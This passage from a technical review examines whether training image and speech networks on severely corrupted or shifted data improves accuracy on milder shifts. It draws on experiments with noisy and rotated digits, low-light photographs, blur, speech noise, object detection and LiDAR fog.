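f_i(x\*) ≈ constant + B(1 − p)(N/C) · (1/d) Σ_k x\*_k (x̄_k^i − x̄_k) + A√(N/(Cd)) · ξ_i

Here x̄^i is the average clean image of class i, x̄ is the average of all clean images and ξ_i is a random fluctuation. A and B depend on the architecture and the type of noise. The middle term is the only one that favours the right class, so the decision rule is

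predicted class = the i with the largest Σ_k x\*_k (x̄_k^i − x̄_k)

The network compares the test image with one template per class, built without any clean images. With two classes, x̄^i − x̄ is half the difference between the class means, and it points in the direction that the weights approach in the two-feature example.

The formula also predicts how well the network will do. The useful term grows with (1 − p)N/C and the fluctuation with √(N/(Cd)). Squaring their ratio gives a signal-to-noise ratio for the network's output:

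SNR ~ (1 − p)² d N/C

Going from 90% to 95% corruption halves 1 − p, so it takes four times as many training images to make up for the loss. A network can learn from images that look like static because averaging thousands of them reveals the faint signal in each one.

Real networks are not infinitely wide, so Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with 2,048 units per layer and 4,000 training images. At p = 0.97, they trained 50 networks on each of 100 noisy copies of the training set. They fitted two constants, shared by all test images and classes, to the average outputs. The fitted formula matched those outputs almost exactly in all three image collections. With a third constant for the size of the fluctuations, it also reproduced the fall in accuracy between p = 0.90 and p = 1. To test the scaling law, they varied the number of images from 1,000 to 4,000 and enlarged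 the images from 784 to 4,096 pixels. On logarithmic axes, the signal-to-noise ratio grew with N × d at a slope of 1.03, where the theory predicts 1. Agreement was similar for additive Gaussian noise and for deeper networks.

At about p = 0.9 and below, the networks departed noticeably from the theory. They were more accurate than the centroid formula, and the gap grew as the corruption became lighter. Similarly, the best rule in the example moves away from equal weights once the noise is light enough for the precise feature to be useful.

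### Training corruption against test corruption

The theory covers clean test images, but Tahmassebpur and colleagues also tested on corrupted ones. On MNIST, they trained 20 networks at each of 21 corruption levels from 0 to 1 and tested every network at 81 levels over the same range. All three standards require a grid of training degree by test degree, and this experiment provides a fine-grained one.

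At every training level, accuracy was highest on clean digits and fell steadily as the test corruption increased. A network trained on heavily corrupted digits therefore did better on mildly corrupted digits than on heavily corrupted ones, which meets the floor standard.

For a fixed test level, the best training level was close to the test level. Networks trained at much heavier corruption than the test did worse than networks trained near the test level, and whether they still beat networks trained on clean digits depended on the size of the gap. Training slightly above the test level beats clean training because accuracy peaks near the match. Training close to p = 1 leaves a network guessing, so it does worse than clean training at any mild test level. No amount of training corruption improved accuracy on clean test images.

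Average accuracy across all test levels peaked at a training level of about 0.65, and the paper suggests this level for users who do not know how corrupted their inputs will be. A user whose inputs are mostly clean would do better with lighter training noise.

With some kinds of noise, training at a slightly higher noise level than the test can work better than matching it. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, added noise to a network's weights instead of its inputs, as happens in some low-power analogue chips. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the test noise level was 0.07, training at 0.07 gave 59.4% accuracy and training at 0.08 gave 61.4%. When the test level was 0.05, training at 0.05 gave 70.4% and training at 0.06 gave 71.0%.

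In a companion experiment on other photographs, matched training generally gave the best results on the training images, so extra noise helped only on new images. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this benefit to better generalisation from a limited training set. The two-feature example omits this effect because it assumes the variances are known exactly. With few training examples, training with noise somewhat above the test level could therefore also help when the noise is on the inputs, although there is little sign of this in the MNIST grid. Even when the noise was on the weights, training with more of it lowered accuracy on a test without noise, from 79.3% after ordinary training to 77.1% after training at 0.08.

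The evidence for the centroid result is narrow. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested only fully connected networks on simple, centred images. They expect the symmetry argument to hold for some other architectures but did not test any. They write that the accuracy depends on how informative the class averages are, and in these collections the averages are very informative. The average of many handwritten zeros still looks like a zero, whereas the average of many dog photographs, taken from different angles against different backgrounds, probably barely resembles a dog. The noise was also independent from pixel to pixel, so the derivation does not apply to fog, blur or rotation, which change neighbouring pixels together.

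### The loss of fine detail in photographs

Convolutional networks detect local patterns and are commonly used for photographs. The evidence on them concerns the features that training on noisy images removes. An image can be split into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and patches of colour, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, point out that natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them. Noise therefore obscures the fine detail first. Fine detail is the precise feature in this case, valuable in a clean image and nearly worthless in a noisy one.

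High-frequency detail is useful for classifying clean images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 50% with only high frequencies left, even though those images look almost empty to a person. Keeping only the lowest frequencies, which makes images look like blobs of colour, gave an accuracy above 30%.

They then compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on Gaussian noise. The noise-trained network was far more robust to high-frequency disturbances, but when the disturbance was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors. One would expect this if training on noise had made the network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes.

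That change lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019), training with Gaussian noise lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 96.2% to 94.1%. The noise strength varied at random between 0 and 0.1, so even full-range training with a fairly low maximum did some harm. The drop was smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 fell from 76.4% to 75.6%, and the larger ResNet-200 lost nothing at a maximum of 0.1 and half a percentage point at 0.2. The noise-trained networks also did worse than ordinary ones on images that contained only high frequencies, which supports the explanation more directly than the drop in clean accuracy. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also attributes the loss on clean images to the removal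 of high-frequency features.

If missing detail is the cause, strong noise should do little harm as long as some detail survives in the training images. Patch Gaussian, a method from Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, provides a test because it adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. On CIFAR-10 the maximum noise strength was 1.0, ten times as high as for noise over the whole image, yet clean accuracy was 96.6%, slightly above that of ordinary training. On ImageNet the ResNet-50 reached 76.0%, recovering about half the lost accuracy.

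*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) compared types of noise at fixed strengths, again on CIFAR-10. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels fully black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. Networks trained with this noise on 20% of the pixels still had a clean accuracy of about 91%, compared with 92% for the mildest version. Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel, did little harm at a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.3 and 0.5 clean accuracy fell, and it fell further as the noisy share of the training set grew. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) found a similar pattern with noise that multiplies the inputs by random factors. A convolutional network's clean accuracy stayed at about 71% up to a noise strength of 0.2 and then declined steadily.

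These experiments mostly measure accuracy on clean images, or on images with the same noise as in training, so they show how much accuracy is lost at degree 0 but not how quickly that loss shrinks as the test noise grows. They also don't show that convolutional networks turn into centroid classifiers.

Frequency also doesn't fully predict what a network will learn. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network scored 90.9% on images with the mildest fog, compared with 96.1% for an ordinary network, and 46.3% on images with the densest fog, compared with 74.3%. The training made the network more robust to random low-frequency disturbances, but fog is not a random disturbance, and matching its frequencies did not make the network robust to it.

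## The direct test: digits and photographs at graded degrees of shift

Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained their networks on corrupted digits alone. A developer who has collected severe data usually has clean data too, and would train on both. Li and colleagues trained models on both and measured their accuracy at the degrees of shift in between. Adding severe data improved accuracy at every milder degree of Gaussian noise. For rotation, low light and impulse noise, it helped reliably only when the severe degree was not too extreme.

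### Four shifts and two networks

Two of the datasets are the noisy and rotated digits described earlier, with ten noise levels up to a standard deviation of 0.8 and eight angles up to 80°. A third, ImpulseNoiseMNIST, adds impulse noise to the same digits, replacing scattered pixels with extreme values. Li and colleagues call their experiments with this dataset preliminary.

The fourth dataset, LowLightCIFAR10, alters the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 to imitate a camera in low light. Each degree of shift darkens the photograph and adds more shot noise, the grain that appears when little light reaches the sensor. Its makers consider it much more realistic than the altered digits.

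For each shift, the comparison includes networks trained on clean images only, on clean and mildly shifted images, and on clean and strongly shifted images. Each training step used 64 images, split evenly between the training degrees, so a network trained on clean and strongly shifted images received 32 of each. The two architectures were a four-layer convolutional network with about 370,000 parameters and ResNet-50, with about 25 million. Both started from random weights, and each result is an average over 20 training runs.

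Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for validation, so the validation set included only the degrees of shift used in training. A developer with no mildly shifted data would also have to choose between models without it.

### Noise and rotation gave opposite answers

With Gaussian noise, networks trained on clean digits and strong noise did better at the milder degrees than networks trained on clean digits alone, which meets the gain standard. They were also, in general, more robust at those degrees than networks trained on clean digits and mild noise. That comes close to the matching standard, though "in general" doesn't mean that a network trained on strong noise equalled the matched one at every degree.

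The gain at degree 1, the mildest noise, must have been small, because a ResNet-50 trained only on clean digits did less than three percentage points worse there than on clean digits. Most of the benefit from training on severe noise must therefore come at higher degrees.

Adding the most strongly rotated digits to the training data did not make the networks robust to intermediate angles. At the mildest angles, it could make them less accurate than networks trained without rotated digits. A developer whose inputs are mostly upright or slightly tilted could therefore lose accuracy by adding such data.

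A larger network did somewhat better, but the pattern was the same. ResNet-50 has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the small network, yet Li and colleagues found that it fell far short of closing the gap. They plot these results as curves without giving numbers for the gains and losses, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

### Removing information and moving the input

Li and colleagues describe noise as a shift that gradually corrupts the predictive features of an image. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, to compare two networks trained on clean digits and the mildest noise. Both were highly accurate on clean digits. The network from ordinary training relied on local details of the strokes, which noise easily destroys. The network trained with CAD, the algorithm that did best at the strongest noise,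 relied more on the overall shape of the digit.

This suggests why training on severe noise also works for light noise. Heavy noise leaves only the overall shape to learn from, and light noise leaves that shape intact. The clean half of the training set keeps fine features useful, and the network tends to lose those features when it trains only on severe examples. Li and colleagues did not run the same comparison on networks trained with severe noise, so this explanation is an inference.

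A linear rule with weights w shows the same thing in numbers. As in the two-feature example, noise scatters the rule's score without changing its average. Let s be the score of a clean image, positive if the rule classifies it correctly. Leaving clipping aside, the probability of an error on that image under noise with standard deviation σ is

error = Φ(−s / (σ‖w‖))

If s is 1.2 times ‖w‖, the error is 6.7% at σ = 0.8 and 0.1% at σ = 0.4. For any image that the rule classifies correctly without noise, reducing the noise always lowers the error rate. A rule that does well on both clean images and very noisy ones therefore also does well at the noise levels in between.

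The same assurance does not hold for rotation, which moves the strokes but removes almost nothing from the image. When the image turns by an angle θ, a point at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2). The end of a stroke 8 pixels from the centre therefore moves 1.4 pixels at 10°, 5.5 pixels at 40° and 10.3 pixels at 80°. Because the strokes are only a few pixels wide, the end of the stroke at 40° is well away from its position in the clean digit, and it is just as far from its position at 80°.

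A detector for the digit 1 could check for ink along a vertical strip or along a strip tilted by 80°. It would recognise every upright 1 and every 1 turned by 80°. If the strips and the 1 are all 16 pixels long and 3 wide, a 1 at 40° crosses the strips only near the centre, with less than a third of its ink in either one, so the detector would probably miss it. Clean-plus-severe training does not penalise a network for learning two separate detectors like this, because the training set contains no digit on which they fail.

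The loss at the mildest angles may have a further cause: digits lying on their side share strokes with upright digits of other classes, so learning to label them moves the decision boundaries close to the clean digits. A 10° tilt that was harmless before can then move a digit across a boundary. Like the strip example, this explanation rests on geometry rather than experimental evidence. The experiment does show that a model can perform well at both ends of a scale without performing well in between, contrary to the edge-alignment argument of Xu and colleagues.

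### Low light and impulse noise

For low-light photographs, the result depended on how severe the training shift was. Networks whose severe training images were at degree 5 were robust to milder degrees, as with Gaussian noise. When those images were at degree 10, the networks performed significantly worse at milder degrees and were less accurate even on clean photographs. Li and colleagues report that impulse noise on digits followed a similar pattern.

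Low light combines the two kinds of change. Darkening lowers an image's pixel values, which multiplying by a constant would undo, but shot noise permanently removes detail. Low light might therefore behave partly like rotation and partly like noise.

Impulse noise doesn't fit this explanation. It destroys pixels without moving any, so by the reasoning above it should have behaved like Gaussian noise, but training at its highest severity did harm. Evidently, a shift that removes information isn't always safe to train on at high severity.

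The difference may lie in how far each scale extends. The Gaussian scale stops while the digits are still readable. At degree 10, after clipping, fully white stroke pixels average 0.72 in brightness and black background pixels average 0.28, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. Averaging over a hundred pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.04, about a twelfth of the contrast between stroke and background, so a network that pools information across the image can still find the digit easily.

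Images with the strongest low light or impulse noise may leave a network much less to learn from. Half of every training step would then go to images that the network can label correctly only by memorising them, which changes the same weights that handle clean images. That would explain why clean accuracy fell at degree 10 but not at degree 5. It would also fit the results of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, whose networks did worse than clean-trained ones at mild corruption when nearly every training pixel was random.

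If this is right, Gaussian noise would also begin to do harm at some standard deviation above 0.8, and the favourable result holds only for the range tested. Extending the noise scale would test this. So would measuring the accuracy of each network trained on severe shift at the degree it was trained on, since low accuracy there would indicate that the images retained little useful information for training.

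### Algorithms designed for unseen conditions

Domain generalisation methods aim to train models that perform well in conditions absent from the training data. They use training data divided into groups, here clean and shifted images, and encourage the network to rely on patterns that hold in every group. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, favours features for which the same classifier is best in every group. CORAL aligns the variances and correlations of the features across groups. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and inter-domain Mixup trains on blends of images from different groups.

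Li and colleagues tested more than 20 such algorithms on the hardest strong-to-mild cases, with the strongest degree as the severe data. Most helped with rotation, but only to a limited extent. With Gaussian noise and low light, only some helped, and by a very small margin. Small gains are unsurprising for Gaussian noise, where ordinary training already worked well. The low-light result is more discouraging, because training on severe data had clearly hurt performance and the algorithms recovered little of the loss.

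These methods can only compare the groups they receive. If one group is upright and the other is turned by 80°, a network can treat both alike without learning anything about 40°. Mixup creates images between the groups, but blending an upright digit with a sideways one produces two overlapping digits instead of one digit at an intermediate angle. This is probably why the improvement under rotation was modest.

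Training on more degrees of shift seems to be the more dependable remedy. When Li and colleagues tested networks on stronger shifts than those in training, adding more training degrees helped, and the advantage of the special algorithms over ordinary training shrank as degrees were added. The networks still differed noticeably in robustness, and those differences shrank slowly.

### Pretrained models and the missing middle

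In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested training data that included the middle of the scale. They took networks pretrained on large image collections, kept their features fixed and fitted only a linear classifier on top (linear probing). They fitted it either to clean digits alone or to all degrees of shift from 0 up to some maximum (full-range training). The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For rotation, each degree of shift is 10°.

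| Shift and training degrees | Test at 0 (clean) | Test at 1 | Test at 2 | Test at 3 | Test at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0 only | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise, 0 to 2 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Noise, 0 to 4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Rotation, 0 only | 98.5 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 80.3 |
| Rotation, 0 to 2 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Rotation, 0 to 4 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 97.8 |

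A single linear classifier trained on all angles up to 40° reached at least 97.2% accuracy at each of them, so the angles don't conflict much, at least in that range and with these features. When training on only clean and severely rotated images fails, the lack of intermediate angles in the data is a likelier cause than one model's inability to handle them all.

For noise, extending the training range from degree 2 to degree 4 left accuracy at degree 2 about the same, at 96.1% compared with 95.8%. It lowered accuracy by one percentage point on clean digits and at degree 1, even though no degree was missing from the training set.

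The same experiments also tested CLIP and showed that pretrained features can be fragile. A linear classifier trained on clean digits with features from CLIP's ResNet-50 fell from 98.1% accuracy to 55.4% at the mildest noise (degree 1), which lowered the accuracy of a network trained from scratch by less than three points. A rotation of 10° lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 96.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that Gaussian noise is very rare in CLIP's training images and rotation more common. Adding digits with degree 1 noise to the linear classifier's training data raised its accuracy on that noise to 95.9%, so the features still held the necessary information.

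### Mild robustness does not extend upwards either

Li and colleagues also asked the converse, whether networks that cope with mild shifts cope with slightly stronger ones, and found that they often don't. Some ResNet-50 networks had ordinary training on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise. The three of these that did best at degree 4 averaged 97.4% accuracy there, 84.0% at degree 5 and 54.8% at degree 6. Accuracy fell abruptly on low-light photographs. Networks with ordinary training on clean and degree 1 photographs scored about 75% on both, but about 20% at degree 2, where guessing gives 10%.

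In the low-light tables of Li and colleagues, the networks that were most accurate under the strongest shift were also not the most accurate under a mild one, which is a small reason for caution about choosing models by their results on severe data. Among networks trained with an algorithm called spectral decoupling, again on degrees 0 and 1, the three best at degree 2 averaged 20.4% at that degree and 13.8% at degree 10. The three best at degree 10 averaged 14.7% at degree 2 and 18.3% at degree 10, and their accuracy on clean photographs was 65.7%, compared with 77.3% for the other three. All the low-light accuracies are close to guessing, so these differences shouldn't carry much weight.

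### How well the design supports the conclusions

As mentioned earlier, the comparison with clean-only training puts a clean-plus-severe network at a disadvantage, because it had half as many clean digits to learn from. Training steps were also limited. Over 5,000 steps, the maximum for the small network, a clean-only network processed 320,000 clean images, counting repeats, while a clean-plus-severe network processed 160,000.

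This makes the result for Gaussian noise more convincing, since severe training did better despite the handicap. For rotation, it makes the loss at the mildest angles harder to interpret. A digit turned by 10° is nearly clean, so part of the loss there may come from training on fewer clean digits. A comparison with a clean-only network trained on 30,000 images, which would match the number of clean images, would show how much.

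The linear-probing results suggest that the handicap is small for digits. Training on five degrees of shift instead of one left about a fifth as many clean images, but clean accuracy in the table fell by only 1.3 points for rotation and 1.8 for noise. However, a linear classifier on pretrained features needs far fewer examples than a network trained from random weights.

The handicap also cannot explain why, in the low-light results, training on degrees 0 and 10 lowered accuracy on clean images while training on degrees 0 and 5 did not. Both networks split their training between clean and shifted photographs, so the severity of the shift must account for the difference.

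*Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) provides some independent evidence on the effect of the amount of training data. The study used an image generator to make realistic pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and created graded shifts by drawing the generator's random inputs from regions that overlapped less and less with the region used for the training set. In one experiment, doubling the training set of a small ResNet left its drop in accuracy under the shift about the same. If the same holds for altered digits, halving the clean data should not greatly change how quickly a network's accuracy declines as the shift grows, though it could lower the starting accuracy.

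The lack of data augmentation matters more for practice. Augmentation means randomly altering training images, such as by cropping, flipping or slightly rotating them. Li and colleagues used none in these experiments. Random rotations would have supplied the angles that the training set was meant to omit. Many developers use augmentation, and random tilts of 10° or 15° would cover the mild angles at which training on severe rotations did harm. When Friedman and Chowers applied a standard augmentation method, every network they tested became more accurate and lost accuracy more slowly as the shift grew, but a drop of around ten percentage points remained.

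Both the networks and the images are small by current standards. The larger network did better than the smaller one, so a much larger one might narrow the gap further. Pretraining might help too. On digits turned by large angles, pretrained models whose classifier was trained only on clean images did much better than networks trained from scratch. But the experiments with pretrained models always included every degree of shift up to the maximum, so we can't tell whether such a model could handle the missing angles after training on 0° and 80° alone.

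The strong-to-mild experiments also lack realistic photographs. The closest they come is the low-light images, which are still small pictures altered by a program. The datasets of Friedman and Chowers would suit a follow-up, although their own experiments trained only on unshifted images and so concern the converse question. In one of their shifts, the region from which the generator draws its inputs rotates step by step, much as the digits do. Training on the starting region and the most distant one, then testing on those in between, would show whether the gap found with rotated digits also appears in realistic images.

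## Other recognition experiments: blur, object detection, sensor maps and speech

Li and colleagues mixed clean images into all their severe training data, so they didn't test severe data alone. Experiments with blurred photographs and noisy speech did, and in both, a network trained at a single severe level did very badly on clean inputs. Most of the experiments below date from 2015 to 2021 and used networks that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size in current networks.

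### Blurred photographs

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs. They trained it for three more passes through the ImageNet training set with some or all of the images blurred. To imitate an out-of-focus lens, they replaced each pixel with the average over a disk around it, so a larger radius means a stronger shift. The photographs measured 384 pixels on the shorter side. The table gives the percentage of test images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

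| Fine-tuned on | Test on sharp images | Test at radius 4 | Test at radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 90.9 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 66.9 |
| Radius 8 only | 16.1 | 67.0 | 88.4 |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Sharp and radii 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 87.0 |

The severe-only network fails all three standards, even the floor standard. Its accuracy falls from 88.4% at the training level to 67.0% at half the blur and 16.1% on sharp images. Before its three training passes through blurred photographs, it was right on 90.9% of the sharp ones.

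Clean-plus-severe training avoids that collapse. At radius 4 the network reaches 85.4%, which passes the gain standard by four points. No network was fine-tuned on radius 4 alone, but the one fine-tuned on sharp images and radius 4, a close substitute for matched training, scores 89.8%. Training on severe blur therefore gave a little under half of the improvement available at radius 4. The network also does worse at radius 4 than at either level it was trained on, so it narrowly fails the floor standard. Rotated digits showed a similar weakness between the two training angles. With blur, full-range training almost removes this weakness.

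Lost information can't explain these failures, because a network tuned to the heaviest blur is only 2.5 points less accurate on it than the original network is on sharp images. As a further check, Vasiljevic and colleagues sharpened heavily blurred photographs with an algorithm that was given the exact blur, and the original network's accuracy on them rose from 61.6% to 87.0%.

A likelier reason is that blur weakens fine detail, whereas noise hides it under random variation. In a simple example, two measurements each average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The best rule weights them equally and is right 92.1% of the time. Suppose a severe shift shrinks the first measurement, including its scatter, to a tenth of its size. A rule fitted to the shifted data gives that measurement ten times the weight of the other and is again right 92.1% of the time. On clean data,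 the first measurement returns to full size and the same rule relies on it too heavily, so accuracy drops to Φ(11/√101) = 86.3%. If a milder shift only halves the first measurement, the rule fitted to the severe shift scores 88.0% and the rule fitted to clean data scores 91.0%.

The severe rule in this example fails the floor and gain standards, as the blur-only network did. In the earlier two-feature example, noise lowered the weight on the precise feature. But shrinking raises the weight on whatever has shrunk, so the rule responds too strongly to milder inputs. The fall was far larger in the real network than in this calculation, so other causes probably contributed.

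A network trained on several degrees of blur can adjust to each. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave their full-range network a sharp photograph and a heavily blurred copy, then compared its internal responses. The responses differed strongly in the early layers but were similar by the last pooling layer. This resembles the alignment that Xu and colleagues aimed for. It came from ordinary training on labelled images, although the training set included intermediate degrees of blur.

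### Speech recognisers trained at one noise level

In *Noisy training for deep neural networks in speech recognition*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2015) added white noise to about 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud and recorded without background noise. They trained a separate network at each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from 5 to 30 decibels (dB) and tested each network on speech at 5 to 25 dB and on clean speech. At 5 dB, the noise has about a third of the power of the speech.

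A recogniser trained on clean speech got 4.3% of words wrong on clean speech, and 9.3%, 46.5% and 77.2% wrong with white noise at 20, 10 and 5 dB. Training with white noise generally reduced the errors on noisy speech, most of all when the training and test levels matched, but every level of training noise raised the error rate on clean speech. The network trained at 5 dB was very effective on speech noisier than 10 dB. Its error rate on clean speech was ten times that of the clean-trained network, or roughly 43%, which is nearly as high as the clean-trained network's error rate at 10 dB.

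These results are much worse for severe-only training than those of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, whose networks learned from corrupted digits and did best on clean ones. The way recognisers represent sound may explain the difference. The networks of Yin, Liu and colleagues received the energy in 40 frequency bands, which speech systems usually measure on a logarithmic scale. If noise adds an energy of 100 to every band, a quiet band with an energy of 1 rises by 20 dB, while a loud band with an energy of 1,000 rises by only 0.4 dB. Noise can raise or lower a pixel's value, but it always raises the reading in a quiet band. The quiet bands of clean speech therefore lie far below anything in the training data of a network trained only at 5 dB. Noise in speech may thus act partly like rotation, by moving the input.

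How much a mismatch raises the error rate also depends on the kind of noise. Car noise is mostly in the low frequencies and leaves most speech patterns intact, so even at 5 dB the network trained on clean speech had an error rate of only 5.9%. Matched training was again best for car noise, but the choice of training data made much less difference.

Adding clean speech to the training set largely removed the loss on clean speech. It also improved results on speech with car noise, even though the training noise came from other sources. Yin, Liu and colleagues tested this with training noise at 15 dB, so it may not work as well at 5 dB. They also varied the training noise level around 15 dB. Results on the noise types used in training improved as the standard deviation grew to 10 dB, but got worse again when it became very large.

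### Starting with the noisiest speech

A developer who has data at every noise level can still choose the order in which to train on it. Braun, Neil and Liu (2016), in *A Curriculum Learning Method for Improved Noise Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recurrent network first on speech at 0 dB, where noise and speech are equally strong. When its results stopped improving, they added speech at 5 dB, then at 10 dB, and so on until the training range was 0 to 50 dB. For comparison, they trained the same network on the whole range from the start, and another in the reverse order, from nearly clean speech to the noisiest.

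The table gives the percentage of words wrong when training and testing use the same type of noise. Values can exceed 100 because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said.

| Training | Clean speech | Average, 50 to 0 dB | Average, 0 to −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 13.8 | 29.0 | 109.6 |
| Full range from the start | 13.6 | 16.6 | 64.7 |
| Noisiest first, then widening | 15.9 | 18.1 | 59.5 |

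Training on the noisiest speech first reduced errors on noisier speech but increased them on cleaner speech, although both noise-trained networks finished training on the same range of noise levels. On clean speech, the network that started with the noisiest recordings did worse than one trained without noise. Starting with the least noisy speech gave roughly the same results as using no set order. Early training on severe noise can therefore have effects that later training on milder data doesn't fully remove.

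The schedule may explain part of that result. The network that started at 0 dB reached the full range only after 190 passes through the data and stopped improving about 50 passes later. The network with no set order could train on the full range for up to 150 passes, so it trained more on nearly clean speech.

The severe-first network also learned from every milder level before its final test, so its results provide little evidence about stopping at the severe end. Braun and colleagues reported no results for a network stopped after the first stage, which would be the severe-only case. The 5 dB network of Yin, Liu and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that stopping there would hurt performance on clean speech far more than the two-point loss here.

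Full-range training did not hurt accuracy on clean speech in this experiment, but only when the noise was varied enough. Braun and colleagues mixed each recording with a new stretch of noise on every training pass and also added random noise to the sound features. When they mixed the noise in once and reused the same noisy recordings, the error rate on clean speech was 17.3%. Some of the damage that noisy training does to performance on clean or mildly noisy speech may come from networks learning particular noise recordings.

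### Object detectors and corrupted maps

Images collected in severe conditions may have no labels. *SimROD* (Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2021) adapted object detectors to unlabelled corrupted photographs. A large detector first adapted to the corrupted images and labelled the objects in them, and a smaller detector then learned from those labels. Both trained on collages that mixed crops of clean, human-labelled photographs with crops of corrupted ones, which resembles clean-plus-severe training.

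The main experiments trained detectors on level 3 corruption, on the five-level scale of ImageNet-C. For the smallest detector, average precision, a score that rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections, rose from 42.4 to 68.0, averaged over 15 corruption types and all five levels. With human labels for the corrupted images, it would have reached 71.2. On clean photographs the score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, probably because the adapted detector had 11,540 additional photographs to learn from. The average over levels includes two milder than the training level and two more severe, so it doesn't show the gain on milder corruption separately.

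Ramamonjison and colleagues then varied the severity of the training images. They found large improvements when the training severity was similar to the test severity, and concluded that unlabelled images help as long as they represent the test images. This favours matched training, but they plotted the results without giving the values, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit remains at milder levels. Severe training has an added disadvantage in this setup, because the smaller detector learns from another detector's labels, which contain more mistakes when the images are heavily corrupted.

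In *Fusion of Pervasive RF Data with Spatial Images via Vision Transformers* (2025), Mkrtchyan, Manukyan and colleagues trained a network to correct faulty maps of buildings using radio signals between phones and base stations. In the test maps, each building had a 57% chance of being missing, the rest were displaced by 1.46 metres on average, and a quarter had simplified outlines. The errors in the training maps were this severe, or 1.5 or 2 times as severe. At double severity, 78.5% of buildings were missing, displacements were twice as large, and half of the outlines were simplified.

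The score is the area shared by the predicted and the true buildings, as a percentage of the area covered by either.

| Radio data | Trained at test level | Trained at 1.5 times | Trained at 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles and travel times | 65.8 | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| Signal loss only | 56.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 |

Training at the test level gave the best results with both kinds of radio data, so the networks trained on worse maps fail the matching standard. The 0.4-point gap in the first row could easily be chance, since Mkrtchyan and colleagues used a single random seed. The gaps of five points or more in the second row are less likely to be chance.

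The difference between the rows fits the earlier example of a precise and a vague feature. A network trained on very poor maps should learn to rely less on the map and more on the radio signals, which does little harm when the signals are informative. With no map at all, the network scored 46.9% using angles and travel times but only 32.5% using signal loss, so relying too little on the map does more harm with signal loss.

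Severe training probably still meets the gain standard here. A network trained on perfect maps would probably just learn to copy the map it receives, and copying the faulty test maps scores only about 40%.

### Real fog

Software generated the severity levels in all of these experiments, although Yin, Liu and colleagues mixed in real recordings of cars and cafeterias. Results on simulated data don't always hold for real data. A network that Mkrtchyan and colleagues trained on simulated radio signals scored 40.1% on measurements from Oslo, compared with 62.8% for one trained on the Oslo data.

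*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) comes closer to natural conditions because it tests models in real fog of two densities. LiDAR sensors send out laser pulses and measure distance from the time the echo takes to return. Fog multiplies the strength of the echo from an object at distance R by exp(−2αR), where α grows with the density of the fog. For a car 30 metres away, about 55% of the echo remains when visibility is 300 metres, and less than 3% when it is 50 metres. The fog also sends back an echo, and if that is stronger than the car's, the sensor records a point in the wrong place. Dense fog therefore removes some information, as noise does, and displaces some of the rest, as rotation does.

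The experiment trained five types of detector on 3,469 scenes recorded in clear weather, with and without simulated fog. The simulated visibility varied at random from unlimited down to 50 metres, so this is full-range training. For cars of moderate difficulty, training with simulated fog raised average precision in real dense fog for all five detectors, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. In real light fog, three detectors gained between 0.5 and 1.9 points and two lost about half a point. In clear weather, average precision rose or fell by less than one point.

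Training on simulated fog thus helped little in real light fog, even though the training set included mild fog. If the same holds for other detectors, training only on severe fog would bring little benefit in light fog and could still do harm. The detectors trained without fog scored 5 to 8 points lower in light fog than in clear weather, but the scenes also differed in other ways, so fog may not account for the whole drop.

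None of these studies trained a model on naturally severe recordings and tested it on naturally milder ones. The fog data would allow a small test of this kind, since they include 786 real scenes in dense fog and 946 in light fog. A detector could be trained on the dense-fog scenes, with or without the clear scenes, and tested on the light-fog scenes. The dense-fog scenes contain 1,186 cars but only 28 cyclists, so the test would mainly be informative about car detection.

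## Recovering a signal: denoising, medical image reconstruction and error-correcting decoders

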